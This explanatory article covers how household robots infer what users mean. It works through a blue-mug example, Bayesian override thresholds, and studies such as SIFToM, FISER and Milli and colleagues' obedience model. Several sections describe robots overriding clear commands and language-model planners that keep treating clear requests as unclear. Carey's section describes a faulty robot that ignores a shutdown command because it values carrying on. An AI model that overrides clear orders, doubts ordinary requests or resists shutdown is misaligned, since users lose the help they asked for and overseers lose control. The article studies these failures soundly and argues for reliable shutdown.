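# Household robots trained to act on what users mean: specification failures, generalisation failures and tests of obedience

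## Commands, intentions and the two kinds of failure

A household robot does chores such as fetching things or folding laundry, and its owner directs it largely by talking to it. Talking is convenient, but people leave things out and occasionally say one word when they mean another, so developers train robots to use context as well as words to work out what a user wants. A robot that has learned to correct its user this way may also do so when the user said exactly the right thing.

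A user in a kitchen with one blue mug and one green mug tells a robot, "Bring me the blue mug." The *literal reading* of this command is the action its words describe, which is bringing the blue mug. The *inferred intention* is the robot's estimate of what the user wants, based on both the words and the context. The two may differ if, for example, the user drinks from the green mug every morning and keeps paintbrushes in the blue one. If the robot therefore brings the green mug, it has made an *override*, meaning that it departs from the words because it infers a different intention.

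The mug example comes from Tiffany Horter, a doctoral student in computer science at Oxford. Her paper *Why We Need Fallible Humans in AI Alignment* treats saying "blue" for "green" as one of the ordinary mistakes people make when instructing machines. She also describes the opposite problem, a robot that doesn't understand context. When its owner comes home with groceries and tells it to "just toss it wherever", the robot hurls them into the wall.

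### Ambiguous, mislabelled and clear commands

"Bring me the mug" is an *ambiguous command* in this kitchen because it fits more than one object. "Bring me the blue mug" is a *mislabelled command* if the user meant the green one. Röder and Eppe (2022), in *Language-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning to Solve Misunderstandings with Action Corrections*, describe the same mistake with toy blocks, where an operator asks for the red cube but means the green one, and the error is entirely the operator's. Horter's user gives an impossible command by asking for a tomato in a house that has none, or asks for a stack of dishes to be put in the dishwasher, wrongly assuming that all of them are dishwasher-safe. All of these are *faulty commands*.

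A *clear command* picks out one feasible action and matches what the user means. "Bring me the blue mug" is a clear command when the user wants the blue mug.

So the clear command and the mislabelled one can consist of the same five words, spoken in the same kitchen. Only the user's intention differs, and the robot has no direct view of that. Ambiguity is easier to spot, since the robot can count the mugs, and a missing tomato is easier still. To catch a mislabelled command, the robot has to doubt a sentence with nothing visibly wrong in it, using evidence from outside the sentence, such as the user's habits. (Probability theory supplies a formula for weighing that evidence against the words.)

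A robot may bring the wrong mug because it misperceived the scene, not because it overrode the command. Röder and Eppe also discuss a robot whose vision system mistakes a red apple for a tomato, although the user's command was clear. A robot that sees the green mug as blue under a yellow lamp is still acting on the command, and a more accurate vision system would fix the error.

### How often people give faulty commands

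Two research groups have counted, under nearly opposite conditions.

Dogan, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *A Model-Agnostic Approach for Semantically Driven Disambiguation in Human-Robot Interaction*, showed ten people a video of a single walk through a cluttered house. They then showed each person pictures of eight objects and asked for an instruction that would send a robot to fetch each one. Of the 80 instructions, 29 gave the correct room and location. Of the other 51 (64% of the total), 22 were ambiguous ("it's on a shelf", in a house with shelves in several rooms), 16 gave the wrong location and 13 gave no location.

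That figure needs careful handling. The researchers chose a house that nobody could memorise, to imitate a user who has forgotten where something is, and they counted faults in how commands specified location. A user who asks for the blue mug without adding "on the counter" has done nothing wrong if the house holds only one blue mug. The 16 wrong locations, a fifth of the total, are closer to mislabelled commands.

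Nishikawa, Aoyama and colleagues (2023) gave their users a much easier task in *Naming Objects for Vision-and-Language Manipulation*. They put six to eight household objects on a desk, in 20 different arrangements, and had each of 15 volunteers write one pick-and-place instruction per arrangement, 300 in all. The volunteers knew that each instruction had to identify its target uniquely. An experienced annotator then checked the instructions and judged 51 of them, or 17%, ambiguous or incorrect. In 31 the wording fitted several objects, and in 24 the volunteer had misdescribed the target, as in "pick up the cat" when the only animal in view is a dog. Four instructions had both faults. The paper also cites an earlier experiment by Hatori and colleagues, in which 21% of instructions fitted more than one object.

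These faults made the group's robot system fail more often. In simulation it carried out 57.0% of all 300 instructions but only 31.4% of the 51 faulty ones, which works out at about 62% for the rest. When the user had already taught the system a name for the object and used that name, success on the faulty instructions rose to 62.7%.

For the blue mug, the most relevant figure is probably the 24 misdescriptions, 8% of the total. It is an unreliable estimate of the *slip rate*, the probability that a user names the wrong thing, because the volunteers were writing carefully about unfamiliar objects and only one person judged the results. Neither experiment measured slips by people calling across their own kitchens, who know the mugs far better and take much less care over their words.

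The 17% figure also means that 83% of the instructions were fine. If ordinary use is similar, most commands a home robot hears will be clear, and what it learns from faulty commands must not change how it responds to clear ones.

### The planner and the model that moves the arm

Many current robots use two neural networks to handle language. The *planner* is a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text and produces text. It uses the command and the camera view to choose the steps, such as "go to the counter", "pick up the blue mug" and "carry it to the sofa". A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, then converts each of these short instructions, along with live camera images, into movements of the arm and hand. Some designs use a single network for both jobs.

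The split matters because either part can make the robot pick up the wrong mug. The planner may infer that the user misspoke and pass on "pick up the green mug". Or it may pass on "blue" correctly, and the VLA may still reach for the green mug because it usually picked up green mugs from similar counters in training. The user sees the same mistake either way, but a developer can at least read the planner's steps to see which colour it passed on.

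Commercial robots vary in how much interpreting they do. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that owners of NEO, a humanoid from 1X, set its chores by voice or in an app, and that a model named Redwood controls its walking and its hands together. Promotional videos show it taking a mug from someone and carrying it to the kitchen. For chores it has not learned, the owner can book a 1X employee, who interprets the request and steers the robot through a virtual-reality headset. In an early press trial, with a person steering throughout, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge. The Flourish 1, a smaller robot on wheels, has less to interpret because, according to Digitec's *Flourish 1*, the owner demonstrates each chore through a phone and later starts the learned routine with a spoken command.

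The firmest evidence of which of these robots customers had in late 2026 comes from China. The manufacturer PrimeBOT announced its 10,000th "personal robot" on 8 November 2026, and Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* adds that the company began delivering its first Q1 and T1 models in seven cities on 1 October. This is evidence that customers received robots, but not that the robots do housework, and Global Times describes the products in this market as companions and assistants as much as servants.

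Household robots in the United States are mostly still at the order stage. 1X offers NEO for $20,000 with priority delivery in 2026. When production began, Oitzman reported in The Robot Report that the first units were going to the company's own research and home tests. In autumn, Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* still listed NEO as open for pre-order and presented the delivery dates as company plans. Weave Robotics launched its laundry-folding Isaac 1 in July at $7,999, as Popa (2026) reported in *Weave Robotics Isaac 1*, and Flourish plans to deliver its first 50 machines in December. One humanoid already cleans customers' homes in San Francisco for $30 an hour, but its maker, Tau Robotics, runs it with a remote operator, according to Newsit's *Ρομπότ στο Σαν Φρανσίσκο κάνει σκούπισμα, σφουγγάρισμα και το σπίτι «λαμπίκο»*, which cites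 Reuters.

Robots that work alone in unfamiliar homes are slightly further along than those orders suggest. The American company Figure reported in September that its robots finished 56% of whole tasks, such as making a bed, in 30 homes where they had never trained, according to Market Business News. A version that had not trained on the company's recordings of human behaviour finished 9%. Figure ran these trials itself, and they measured whether the robots finished chores, not whether they brought the mug a user asked for.

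### "Do What I Mean"

People wanted machines that act on what they mean long before any of these products existed. Xerox's *1983 Interlisp Reference Manual* traces this goal to 1968, when Warren Teitelman added an error-correcting tool called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean", to a version of the programming language Lisp.

*Automated programmering* (Teitelman, 1972) explains how DWIM handles mistakes such as typing DEFIN instead of DEFINE. Lisp has no function called DEFIN, so an error occurs, which triggers DWIM. DWIM compares the unknown word with lists of known names, including names the programmer has used recently, and finds a close match. It then prints the correction and carries on. If the mistake is in the programmer's own stored program, DWIM displays the proposed change and waits for approval, but goes ahead if no answer arrives within a set time. The programmer can undo any correction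 afterwards. The Interlisp-D Reference Manual's *DWIM* chapter describes two settings: TRUSTING, in which the tool makes most corrections without approval, and CAUTIOUS, in which it requests approval first.

DWIM was tolerable because, with few exceptions, it stepped in only after the literal reading had failed. Teitelman defended it on the grounds that the programmer would have had to intervene anyway, so a bad correction left them almost no worse off. According to the manual, the one exception was a mistaken correction that set off something destructive before anyone could stop it, but this had not yet happened. Programmers' folklore does include such an incident, which may be embellished but illustrates a real danger. According to *DWIM*, an entry in the slang dictionary known as the Jargon File, somebody typed "delete *$", which covers only files whose names end in a dollar sign, and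 DWIM took it for "delete *", which covers every file.

Teitelman's paper contains a case very close to the blue mug. A user tells the system to strip a property from every item in a list named ELTS, then realises that he meant the list ELEMENTS. The command is well formed, so it runs without triggering DWIM, and the user types UNDO and repeats the operation with the right name. Teitelman's system thus handled a command that named the wrong thing by obeying it and making the result easy to reverse.

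A robot trained to infer intentions gets no error message when a command differs from what the user meant. If there is a blue mug on the counter, the robot can easily carry out "Bring me the blue mug" even if the user meant something else, so it must judge when to doubt the words. UNDO is also less useful in a kitchen than in software, because the robot can put back a mug it has moved but can't restore one it has broken.

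### Specification failure and generalisation failure

Quanta Magazine's December 2022 column *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* treats DWIM as a small version of the modern alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to do what people mean. It presents two anecdotes about training gone wrong side by side, but they illustrate different failures.

A programmer wanted his Roomba vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture, so he connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised hits on the front bumper. The Roomba began driving backwards, because it had no rear bumper to register a hit. This is a *specification failure*, in which the labels or rewards used in training favour behaviour that the developer did not want. A kitchen robot could fail in the same way if the people labelling its training examples marked the green mug as correct even when the user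 wanted the blue one, and the robot learned from those labels.

In the other anecdote, a researcher grew suspicious of an image classifier that was doing too well. It was sorting pictures by how long each file took to open, because the classes were stored in databases with slightly different access times. Nothing in the story suggests that any label was wrong. The rule worked on the training files but would fail once somebody moved them. This is a *generalisation failure*, in which the training signal is right on every training case but the learned rule gives unwanted behaviour on new ones. In the kitchen, every user who asked for the "blue mug" during training had misspoken and wanted the green one, and every label was correct. But the robot learned to bring the green mug to anyone who says "blue", including the first user who means it. When a system remains this competent but pursues the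 wrong goal, researchers call the failure *goal misgeneralisation*.

The user receives the same green mug either way, so the developer cannot identify the cause from the behaviour alone and has to check whether any training examples rewarded the wrong mug. If some did, the developer can start by correcting their labels. Otherwise, relabelling will not help, and the robot needs examples that its training left out, such as a user who asks for the blue mug and wants it.

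## How a robot infers the object a user meant

The formula for weighing a user's words against the context is Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory. Several research groups have built assistants that use it or something close to it.

### The formula

Call the command u, the context c and a possible intention g. For each intention, the robot calculates:

P(g | u, c) ∝ P(u | g, c) × P(g | c)

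The left-hand side is the *posterior*, the probability that the user wants g given the words and the context. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The robot calculates the product on the right for every possible intention, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the probabilities add up to 1.

P(g | c) is the *context prior*, the probability the robot gives to an intention before it hears the command. The simplest way to estimate it is from past behaviour. If the user took the green mug on 90 of the last 100 mornings, the robot can start at about 0.90. The robot can also use the current task, since somebody who has just put a bowl and milk on the table probably wants cereal. For situations the robot has never observed, a developer can get the prior from a language model, whose training text includes many descriptions of what people usually do in kitchens.

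P(u | g, c) is the *likelihood*, the probability that a user who wants g would say the words u in context c. For "Bring me the blue mug", it is high if the user wants the blue mug and low, but not zero, if the user wants the green one. How low depends on the slip rate, which a developer could estimate by counting how often users correct themselves ("no, sorry, the green one"). When the user speaks the command, the likelihood must also account for the speech recogniser's mistakes, because the robot works from a transcript.

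### When context outweighs the word "blue"

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the user always names a colour and has a slip rate of 2%, whichever mug they want. Someone who wants the blue mug then says "blue" with probability 0.98, and someone who wants the green mug says "blue" with probability 0.02. The context prior for green is 0.90. When the robot hears "blue", the two products are:

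- green: 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018
- blue: 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.098

They add up to 0.116, so the posterior for green is 0.018 / 0.116, or 0.155. The robot brings the blue mug, even though the user nearly always drinks from the green one.

If the prior for green is 0.99, the products become 0.0198 for green and 0.0098 for blue. The posterior for green is now 0.669, so a robot that acts on the more probable intention overrides the instruction and brings the green mug.

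The switch happens at a definite point. Write p for the prior for green and ε for the slip rate. Green wins when

εp > (1 − ε)(1 − p)

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives 1 − p − ε + εp. The term εp then appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

p > 1 − ε

With two objects and the same slip rate for both, context outweighs a clear word exactly when the prior probability of the object that context favours exceeds one minus the slip rate. Here the threshold is 0.98. If the slip rate were 8%, the share of objects misdescribed in Nishikawa and colleagues' desktop experiment, the threshold would fall to 0.92.

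Justifying a prior of 0.98 takes many observations of the user's habit. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a run of observations, puts the chance of green at (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n mornings that were all green. The estimate passes 0.98 after 49 such mornings, or after 99 mornings if the user chose blue on one of them.

In 10,000 requests with a prior of 0.99 for the green mug, the user wants green 9,900 times and says "blue" by mistake in 198 of those. The user wants blue in the other 100 and says so in 98. The robot therefore hears "blue" 296 times and brings the green mug every time. It is right 198 times, compared with 98 if it had obeyed, but it disobeys all 98 requests in which the user wanted the blue mug and clearly asked for it.

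The calculation assumed that the user names a colour whichever mug they want, but real people may not. Somebody who wants their usual mug can just say "my mug", and has more reason to mention the colour when they want a different one. Suppose the user names a colour 30% of the time when they want the green mug and 90% of the time when they want the blue one. The likelihoods of the command become 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.006 for green and 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.882 for blue. Even with a prior of 0.99, the posterior for green is only 0.402, so the robot brings the blue mug. A robot that ignores how people choose their words will too often bring this user the green mug when they asked for the blue one.

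### Repairing misheard speech

A misheard word causes much the same trouble as a misspoken one. *SIFToM* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a cook who is making a salad and asks for a tomato over background noise. A speech recogniser may turn the word into "potato", but a robot that can see the salad has reason to correct it. The "ToM" in the system's name stands for "theory of mind", psychologists' term for working out what other people want and believe.

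The system first transcribes the user's speech with Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI. A language model then turns the transcript into a job for the robot, such as "get the tomato", with a probability. If the job is possible in the scene and its probability exceeds a set threshold, the robot does it straight away.

Otherwise the system uses the context. It assumes that people act fairly efficiently, so it can compare how well each possible goal explains what the person has done so far. It uses the most likely goals to work out which jobs the person might give the robot. It then multiplies each job's probability by the language model's score for how well the job fits the transcript, and the robot does the job with the highest product.

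In a demonstration with Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, a person put a bowl and milk on the table and asked for the cereal. Noise turned the request into "Can you pass the CD box?" There was no CD in sight, so the system used the context. The bowl and milk suggested cereal, or possibly coffee, and "cereal box" sounds more like "CD box" than "coffee" does, so Spot fetched the cereal.

For a larger test, the researchers recorded five people giving instructions for chores in a simulated home, then added noise, accents and mispronunciations to produce 3,080 recordings. SIFToM identified the right job in 74% of them, compared with 64% for Whisper combined with a language model that lacked the context, and 80% for human listeners. A system that watched the person but ignored the speech got 44%, so in this test even garbled speech was more useful than context alone.

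The order reversed in 36 videos of a person making breakfast in a real room. Watching alone scored 64% and Whisper alone 50%, probably because there were only a few breakfasts to choose from. SIFToM scored 83% and human viewers 100%.

The threshold in the first step keeps the robot from reinterpreting clear commands. If there is a potato on the counter and the system is confident that the person said "potato", the robot fetches the potato even if the person is making a salad. By the same rule, it would bring the blue mug. This makes SIFToM similar to DWIM, which nearly always left a command unchanged unless the literal reading had failed. As a result, SIFToM can't catch a mislabelled command, where the system is confident of what the person said and the named object is present but isn't the one they meant.

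### Predicting the task before acting

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions*, trained a neural network to infer which object a user means. In their example, a woman tidying a room has put several books into a box and asks a robot, "Could you pass that from the sofa?" Her earlier actions suggest that she wants any book still on the sofa, though her words alone don't identify an object.

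The model, called FISER, works in two stages. Its first layers predict the robot's task, such as handing over one particular book, from a description of the room, the person's actions so far and the instruction. The remaining layers receive this predicted task instead of the instruction and choose the robot's movements. One version first predicts which part of her plan the person wants help with, such as getting all the books into the box, and then predicts the robot's task.

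The researchers tested FISER on HandMeThat, a simulated household described entirely in text. The benchmark has four levels of instruction:

- Level 1 instructions are unambiguous.
- At Level 2, the person's earlier actions settle what she means.
- At Level 3, the robot must also consider why she chose those words. If she wanted the only coat in the room, she would have no reason to add "from the sofa", but with books lying everywhere she would.
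- At Level 4, nothing in the scene settles the matter, and the robot can only rely on what people tend to want.

The table gives percentage success rates from Wan and colleagues' tests. GPT-4 Turbo, a general-purpose language model that newer models now outperform, was instructed to infer the user's intention first.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 80 | 40 | 30 |
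| GPT-4 Turbo | 80 | 36 | 18 | 17 |
| Network that predicts only actions | 78 | 55 | 36 | 38 |
| FISER, predicting the task first | 89 | 74 | 52 | 43 |
| FISER, predicting plan and task first | 72 | 74 | 52 | 51 |

Predicting the task first helped at every level. Surprisingly, FISER did better than people on the two hardest levels, probably because of the context prior. The network had trained on many examples of this simulated person's behaviour, so it had much more chance than the human players to learn what she tends to want. This advantage might not carry over to a real household with different habits.

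Also predicting the person's plan raised success on Level 4 from 43% to 51% but cut it on Level 1 from 89% to 72%. Level 1 is the closest HandMeThat comes to a user who asks for the blue mug and wants it. Wan and colleagues suggest that simple tasks don't require knowledge of the person's plan, and that predicting it leaves the network less capacity for choosing movements. That may partly explain the drop on Level 1, but the network's accuracy in identifying the object also fell there, from 93% to 82%. In this version the later layers receive the predicted plan instead of the person's actual movements, so a wrong guess about the plan can easily lead to a wrong guess about the object, even when the instruction is clear.

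### Common sense from a language model

A robot in a new home has no record of its user's habits, but it can sometimes infer which object the user means from where they are and what they are doing. *Situated Instruction Following* (Min, Puig and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks, "Can you bring me a cup?" The user probably means the dirty cup in the living room if they are wearing rubber gloves at the kitchen sink, but a clean cup if they are at the bathroom sink.

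A language model can also generate possible intentions that no developer listed. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a cooking assistant that works this way. If a person asks for "a quick Italian dinner" and starts boiling water, a language model lists dishes that fit, and scores from a language model guide what the robot fetches next.

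In 967 simulated cooking sessions, the assistant took an average of 4.9 unnecessary steps when it could not ask questions. Systems that used only the person's words or only their actions took between 11 and 13. The assistant's first guess at the dish was right only 57.5% of the time, barely better than the best of those systems. It gained more from having the right dish among its top three guesses, which it did 98% of the time, because several dishes often call for the same next ingredient.

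Common sense also includes knowing when a command needs no further interpretation, and language models have done badly at this. In one task that Min and colleagues designed, a simulated person asks for a cup, mentions where they will be ("I will be organizing my bed") and walks off. If the house has several bedrooms, the robot should follow for a while to see which one the person enters, but if there is only one, it should go and get the cup.

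The better of two systems used OpenAI's GPT-4o as its planner. Every 20 steps, the planner classified the evidence about where the person was going as sufficient or insufficient. With perfect vision, the robot succeeded on 75% of the ambiguous tasks but only 15% of the clear ones. The planner kept classifying the evidence as insufficient, even when there was only one plausible destination, so the robot kept following the person.

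The 15% result is evidence that the planner doubted clear requests, not that the robot brought the wrong thing. The researchers counted a clear task as failed if the robot followed the person for more than 50 steps, so in some failed tasks the robot might eventually have delivered the cup. The planner's prompt also included a warning that its observations might be incomplete or wrong, which could have encouraged the doubt.

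Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Action*, found a similar tendency in a grid-based game. A simulated person walks towards a locked door and asks an assistant for help in reaching a gem. A person who asks "Can you get the red key?" may also need a yellow key, if there is a yellow door behind the red one. Eight of the 20 scenarios in this Instruction Inference task had clear instructions, six had incomplete ones and six had ambiguous ones. GPT-4o inferred the person's goal in 50% of the scenarios when its prompt included two solved games, and in 85% when it included seven worked examples of the reasoning. The 52 human participants averaged 80%.

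The models also had to label each instruction clear or unclear. The published scores imply that with the first prompt, all three models tested, including GPT-4o, labelled all eight clear instructions unclear. With the seven worked examples, GPT-4o still mislabelled five of the eight. The sample is very small, and GPT-4o inferred most of the goals despite the wrong labels. But a household robot that treats nearly every command as unclear will often look for hidden intentions that the user doesn't have.

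None of these experiments directly tests a case like the blue mug, in which the user names the wrong object. The harder instructions in HandMeThat and the ambiguous ones in Min and colleagues' tasks leave information out. Saad and colleagues excluded instructions that contain false information. SIFToM comes closest, because the researchers replaced words with similar-sounding ones in some of the recordings, but its real-world demonstration depended on the named object being absent. Success on ambiguous or misheard commands is therefore weak evidence that a robot can tell when a user has named the wrong object.

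### Indirect requests

"Can you bring me the blue mug?" is literally a question about what the robot can do, but the user is asking for the mug. Linguists call such a sentence an indirect speech act. The formula can handle it without a slip rate, because the words are normal for both a question and a request, and the context prior can largely determine which one the robot infers. *Reasoning Requirements for Indirect Speech Act Interpretation* gives the example of "can you open the door?", which is usually a request but may be a real question when a caregiver asks it of someone with a physical disability. Similarly, a new owner who asks a robot "Can you fold laundry?" may just want to know whether it can.

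Williams, Thames and colleagues (2018), in *Thank You for Sharing that Interesting Fact!*, studied what happens when a robot takes indirect requests literally. Their 49 participants interacted with a robot in several scenarios, including one where it was a waiter in a pretend restaurant. An experimenter controlled the robot from another room. In one conversation, which IEEE Spectrum's *How Not to Order Water from a Robot Waiter* reproduces, a participant asked "Can I have one water?" The robot replied that this was permissible, then asked for the order again. The participant tried about a dozen phrasings before "My order is water" worked.

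Most participants used indirect requests, which made up most of what they said about the task. They often kept using them after the robot failed to understand. These failures made the robot worse at its job and lowered participants' opinion of it.

The problem may be worse in restaurants than elsewhere, because people order food using set polite phrases. Threlkeld and de Ruiter (2022) found that people rarely phrased requests as questions in open conversation, and that a sentence's grammatical form was often a good guide to its purpose. Briggs, Williams and Scheutz (2017) found that people were especially indirect with robots in settings with strong social conventions. Their methods for inferring the intended meaning handled every indirect request in their experiments.

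Recognising that a question is meant as a request is probably the easiest and safest kind of inference for a household robot. If the robot treats "Can you bring me the blue mug?" as a request, it fetches the mug instead of answering "yes", but it gains no reason to doubt the word "blue".

### Slip rates that developers can and cannot read

In the mug calculation, a developer can read the slip rate, compare it with how often users misspeak, and change it. A slip rate of 2% puts the override threshold at 98%. If the rate is zero, the robot brings the blue mug however strong the user's habits are, as long as there is any chance that the user wants it.

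A trained network such as FISER has no such setting. It learns from examples which intentions tend to go with which words and contexts, and its weights absorb the slip rate in those examples, even if that is far higher than the real one. A developer can inspect the task that FISER predicts and see that it has chosen the green mug, but not why. If a network gives green a probability of 67%, it may have learned a strong expectation that the user wants green (a 99% prior with a 2% slip rate), or it may have learned to give less weight to what people say (a 90% prior with a slip rate of about 18%). The developer can tell which only by testing the robot's behaviour, for example by keeping the command the same and changing the context until the robot switches mugs.

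Some systems fall in between. SIFToM explicitly multiplies its two sources of evidence, and developers can set the threshold below which it uses the context. But a language model scores how well a job fits the transcript, and that score mixes the chance of a misheard word with the model's own estimate of how common each job is. Ghose and colleagues let developers adjust how much weight the robot gives to stated preferences and to inferred goals, but acknowledge that scoring with a language model makes the results more variable and harder to explain.

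Explicit calculation also has a drawback, because the robot needs a list of intentions to compare. That list is trivial to write for two mugs. Ying and colleagues say that SIFToM needs every possible goal specified in advance, which limits its use in more complex settings. A developer can list the goals for a few breakfasts, but could hardly list everything a family might ask for in a whole house.

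## Following the words or following the inferred intention

If a user asks for the blue mug but a robot calculates a 67% chance that they want the green one, the robot has to decide whether to follow the user's words or its own estimate. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) worked out what a robot gains by trusting its estimate and what it loses if its model of the user is wrong. They doubt that either policy is always right. For example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident.

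### Orders, obedience and autonomy advantage

In each round of their model, a person orders an action, and a robot takes either that action or a different one. Both receive the same reward, which measures how good the robot's action was for the person. The person knows what makes an action good, and the robot has to learn it from the orders.

The reward is a weighted sum of the action's *features*, the properties that the person might care about. For fetching a mug, these might be the mug's colour, its size and how far away it is. The weights, written θ, are the person's preferences. If φ(a) is the list of features of action a, then:

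R(a) = θ · φ(a)

Milli and colleagues account for the person's occasional bad orders by assuming that people are *noisily rational*: the probability of ordering action a is proportional to exp(R(a)/β). If β is close to zero, the person nearly always orders the best action, and if β is very large, the orders are almost random. In between, people make minor mistakes more often than serious ones. That is plausible for poor choices but less so for slips of the tongue, since somebody can say "blue" instead of "green" however much they care about the mug.

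The model also does not distinguish a slip from a poor choice, and treats both as bad orders. The robot overrides a user who says "blue" but means green, as well as a user who does want the blue mug but would be happier with the green one.

Milli and colleagues then define two quantities. *Obedience* is the probability that the robot follows the order. *Autonomy advantage* is the extra reward that the robot can expect compared with following the order:

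Δ = E[R(robot's action) − R(ordered action)]

For the user who wants the green mug 99% of the time and has a slip rate of 2%, the robot overrides 296 of every 10,000 requests, so its obedience is 97.04%. Over those 10,000 requests, it brings the right mug 100 more times than a robot that always obeys. If the right mug scores 1 and the wrong one 0, its autonomy advantage is 0.01 per request.

### Why a robot with a correct model never does worse

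The best possible robot uses all the orders it has heard so far to calculate the expected reward of every available action, then takes the action with the highest expected reward. The ordered action is always one of the options, so the robot departs from the order only when it expects to do better. If its probabilities are correct, these departures increase its reward on average, so its autonomy advantage is always zero or positive.

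If the person is perfectly rational, a robot that follows inferred intention has no advantage over one that simply obeys, because the ordered action is always the best one available. The optimal robot therefore always obeys. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, a robot that learns from enough orders will eventually recognise the bad ones and do better by ignoring them.

In the long run, the share of orders the robot obeys falls to the share that were right. Milli and colleagues also found that a robot eventually gains more from working with a less rational person, though this takes longer because bad orders are poor evidence about the person's preferences.

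In the two-mug case, the gain is small. Suppose the robot brings the green mug whenever it hears "blue". Its advantage is then the amount by which p, the true probability that the user wants green, exceeds the override threshold, which is one minus the slip rate ε:

Δ = p − (1 − ε)

Even if the user always wants the green mug (p = 1), the advantage of overriding is only ε. With a slip rate of 2%, that is at most two extra correct mugs per 100 requests.

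The possible loss is far larger. Suppose the user has started drinking from the blue mug more often, so the true p is 0.90, but the robot's estimate is still 0.99. The robot continues to override every "blue", and the advantage of overriding is now −0.08. In 10,000 requests it hears "blue" 1,160 times and brings the wrong mug in 980 of them. With an error of nine percentage points in the context prior, the loss from overriding is eight times the gain when the prior was correct.

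### Missing features and extra features

While a wrong prior is an error about something the robot tracks, Milli and colleagues studied a robot that doesn't track everything the person cares about. In their simulations, the robot chose among 10 actions, the person cared about 10 features, and β was 2. They drew the preferences and features at random from normal distributions, then gave the robot too few or too many features.

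When the robot's list had too few features, it disobeyed more than it should have, and its autonomy advantage could turn negative, meaning it would have done better to obey blindly. The paper calls this "rebellion regret". When the list had too many features, the robot was more obedient than it would have been with the correct list. It still did better than it would have by obeying blindly, and its advantage approached the maximum over time because it could learn that the irrelevant features had no weight.

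Suppose the green mug gets a chip in its rim and the user starts asking for the blue one. A robot that keeps track of chips has a possible reason for the change, but one that considers only colour, size and distance can explain the new request only as a mistake, because it has months of evidence that the user prefers the green mug.

In the extreme case, the robot knows about only one feature, so the best action must be the one with the most or the least of that feature. If there are 10 actions, the other eight can never be best, so the robot treats an order for any of them as an error, even if it is the first order it receives. But with 10 random features, each of the 10 actions is best for some possible set of preferences.

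Milli and colleagues conclude that developers should err on the side of a more complex model. A large neural network doesn't have an explicit list of features to extend, but it may similarly fail to account for chips if nobody in its training data ever rejected a mug because of one.

### Getting the user's error rate wrong

The optimal robot needs an accurate estimate of how often people make mistakes. In the mug example, a developer who sets the slip rate at 5% when it is really 2% lowers the override threshold from 0.98 to 0.95. A robot with a prior of 0.96 for green then overrides commands it should obey.

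Milli and colleagues found that a simpler robot avoids this problem. It uses the *maximum-likelihood estimate*, which is the set of preferences that would have made the orders so far most probable. It has no separate prior, but the user's habits still affect the estimate through past orders. The probability of an order depends only on θ/β, so if the developer sets β to twice its correct value, the robot's estimates of the weights also double. This leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged, so the robot acts as it would have with the correct β.

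The maximum-likelihood robot is also at least as obedient to a person's first order as any other robot that infers preferences and acts on them. It complies if some set of preferences would make the order the best choice and the developer has capped the size of the weights. Without a cap, no best estimate exists after one order. The optimal robot might refuse a first order because of its prior.

This protection covers only the amount of noise. If people's mistakes follow a different pattern from the one in the formula, the robot can still draw the wrong conclusions. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people are not truly noisily rational.

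### A trial period of obedience

The same property lets the robot detect that it is missing features. Milli and colleagues had it obey every order for an initial period (10 orders in their simulation). For each order, the robot also estimated the person's preferences from that order alone and checked whether it would have followed the order based on that estimate. With the right features, nearly every order should pass this check. If too many failed, the robot obeyed permanently; otherwise it began to act on its own estimates.

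When features were missing, this robot did better than one that skipped the check. When none were missing, it did just as well.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a case where the check fails. The robot can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. It records every order as a request for that action, so it predicts the orders perfectly and passes. Once it starts choosing for itself, it takes the bad action every time. A kitchen robot might similarly register both a blue mug and a green mug as "mug". The user asks for the blue mug on 10 mornings, the robot records 10 unsurprising requests for a mug, and on the 11th morning it brings the green one.

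Carey also shows how much damage a single programming error can do. In his example, a safe action is worth 1 to the person, while a risky action is worth 2 half the time and −50 the other half. One robot in 10 has a sign error, so it values the −50 outcome at +54 and takes the risk whatever the person orders. The loss of 50 therefore occurs in 5% of games and lowers the person's average score by 2.5, which is more than the person can gain in any game. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey it, because the faulty robot expects 54 for carrying on. If the code forces the robot to shut down on command, the person can earn 0.9 on average.

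The guarantee that a robot never does worse than blind obedience doesn't cover this case, because the faulty robot's beliefs about the reward are wrong. Carey prefers a small, separate piece of code that handles shutdown commands and that developers can verify on its own. He adds that even this can fail if the robot can avoid situations where the command would work. A household robot might have to estimate what the user really wants when it hears "blue", but "stop" should never go through the part of the system that makes that estimate.

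### Who knows more

Milli and colleagues built on an earlier model from the same research group at Berkeley, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). In that model, a robot can act at once, propose the action and let the person veto it, or switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person is rational, proposing is never worse than acting at once.

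Suppose the robot is 90% sure that the user wants the green mug. The right mug is worth +1, the wrong one −1 and no mug 0. If the robot just brings it, the expected value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If it proposes the green mug to a user who always answers correctly, the value is 0.9, because the user vetoes the mistakes. If the user answers wrongly with probability e, the value falls to 0.9 − e. Proposing is therefore better only while the user is wrong less than 10% of the time, which is how often the robot would be wrong by itself. (This leaves out the nuisance of being asked.)

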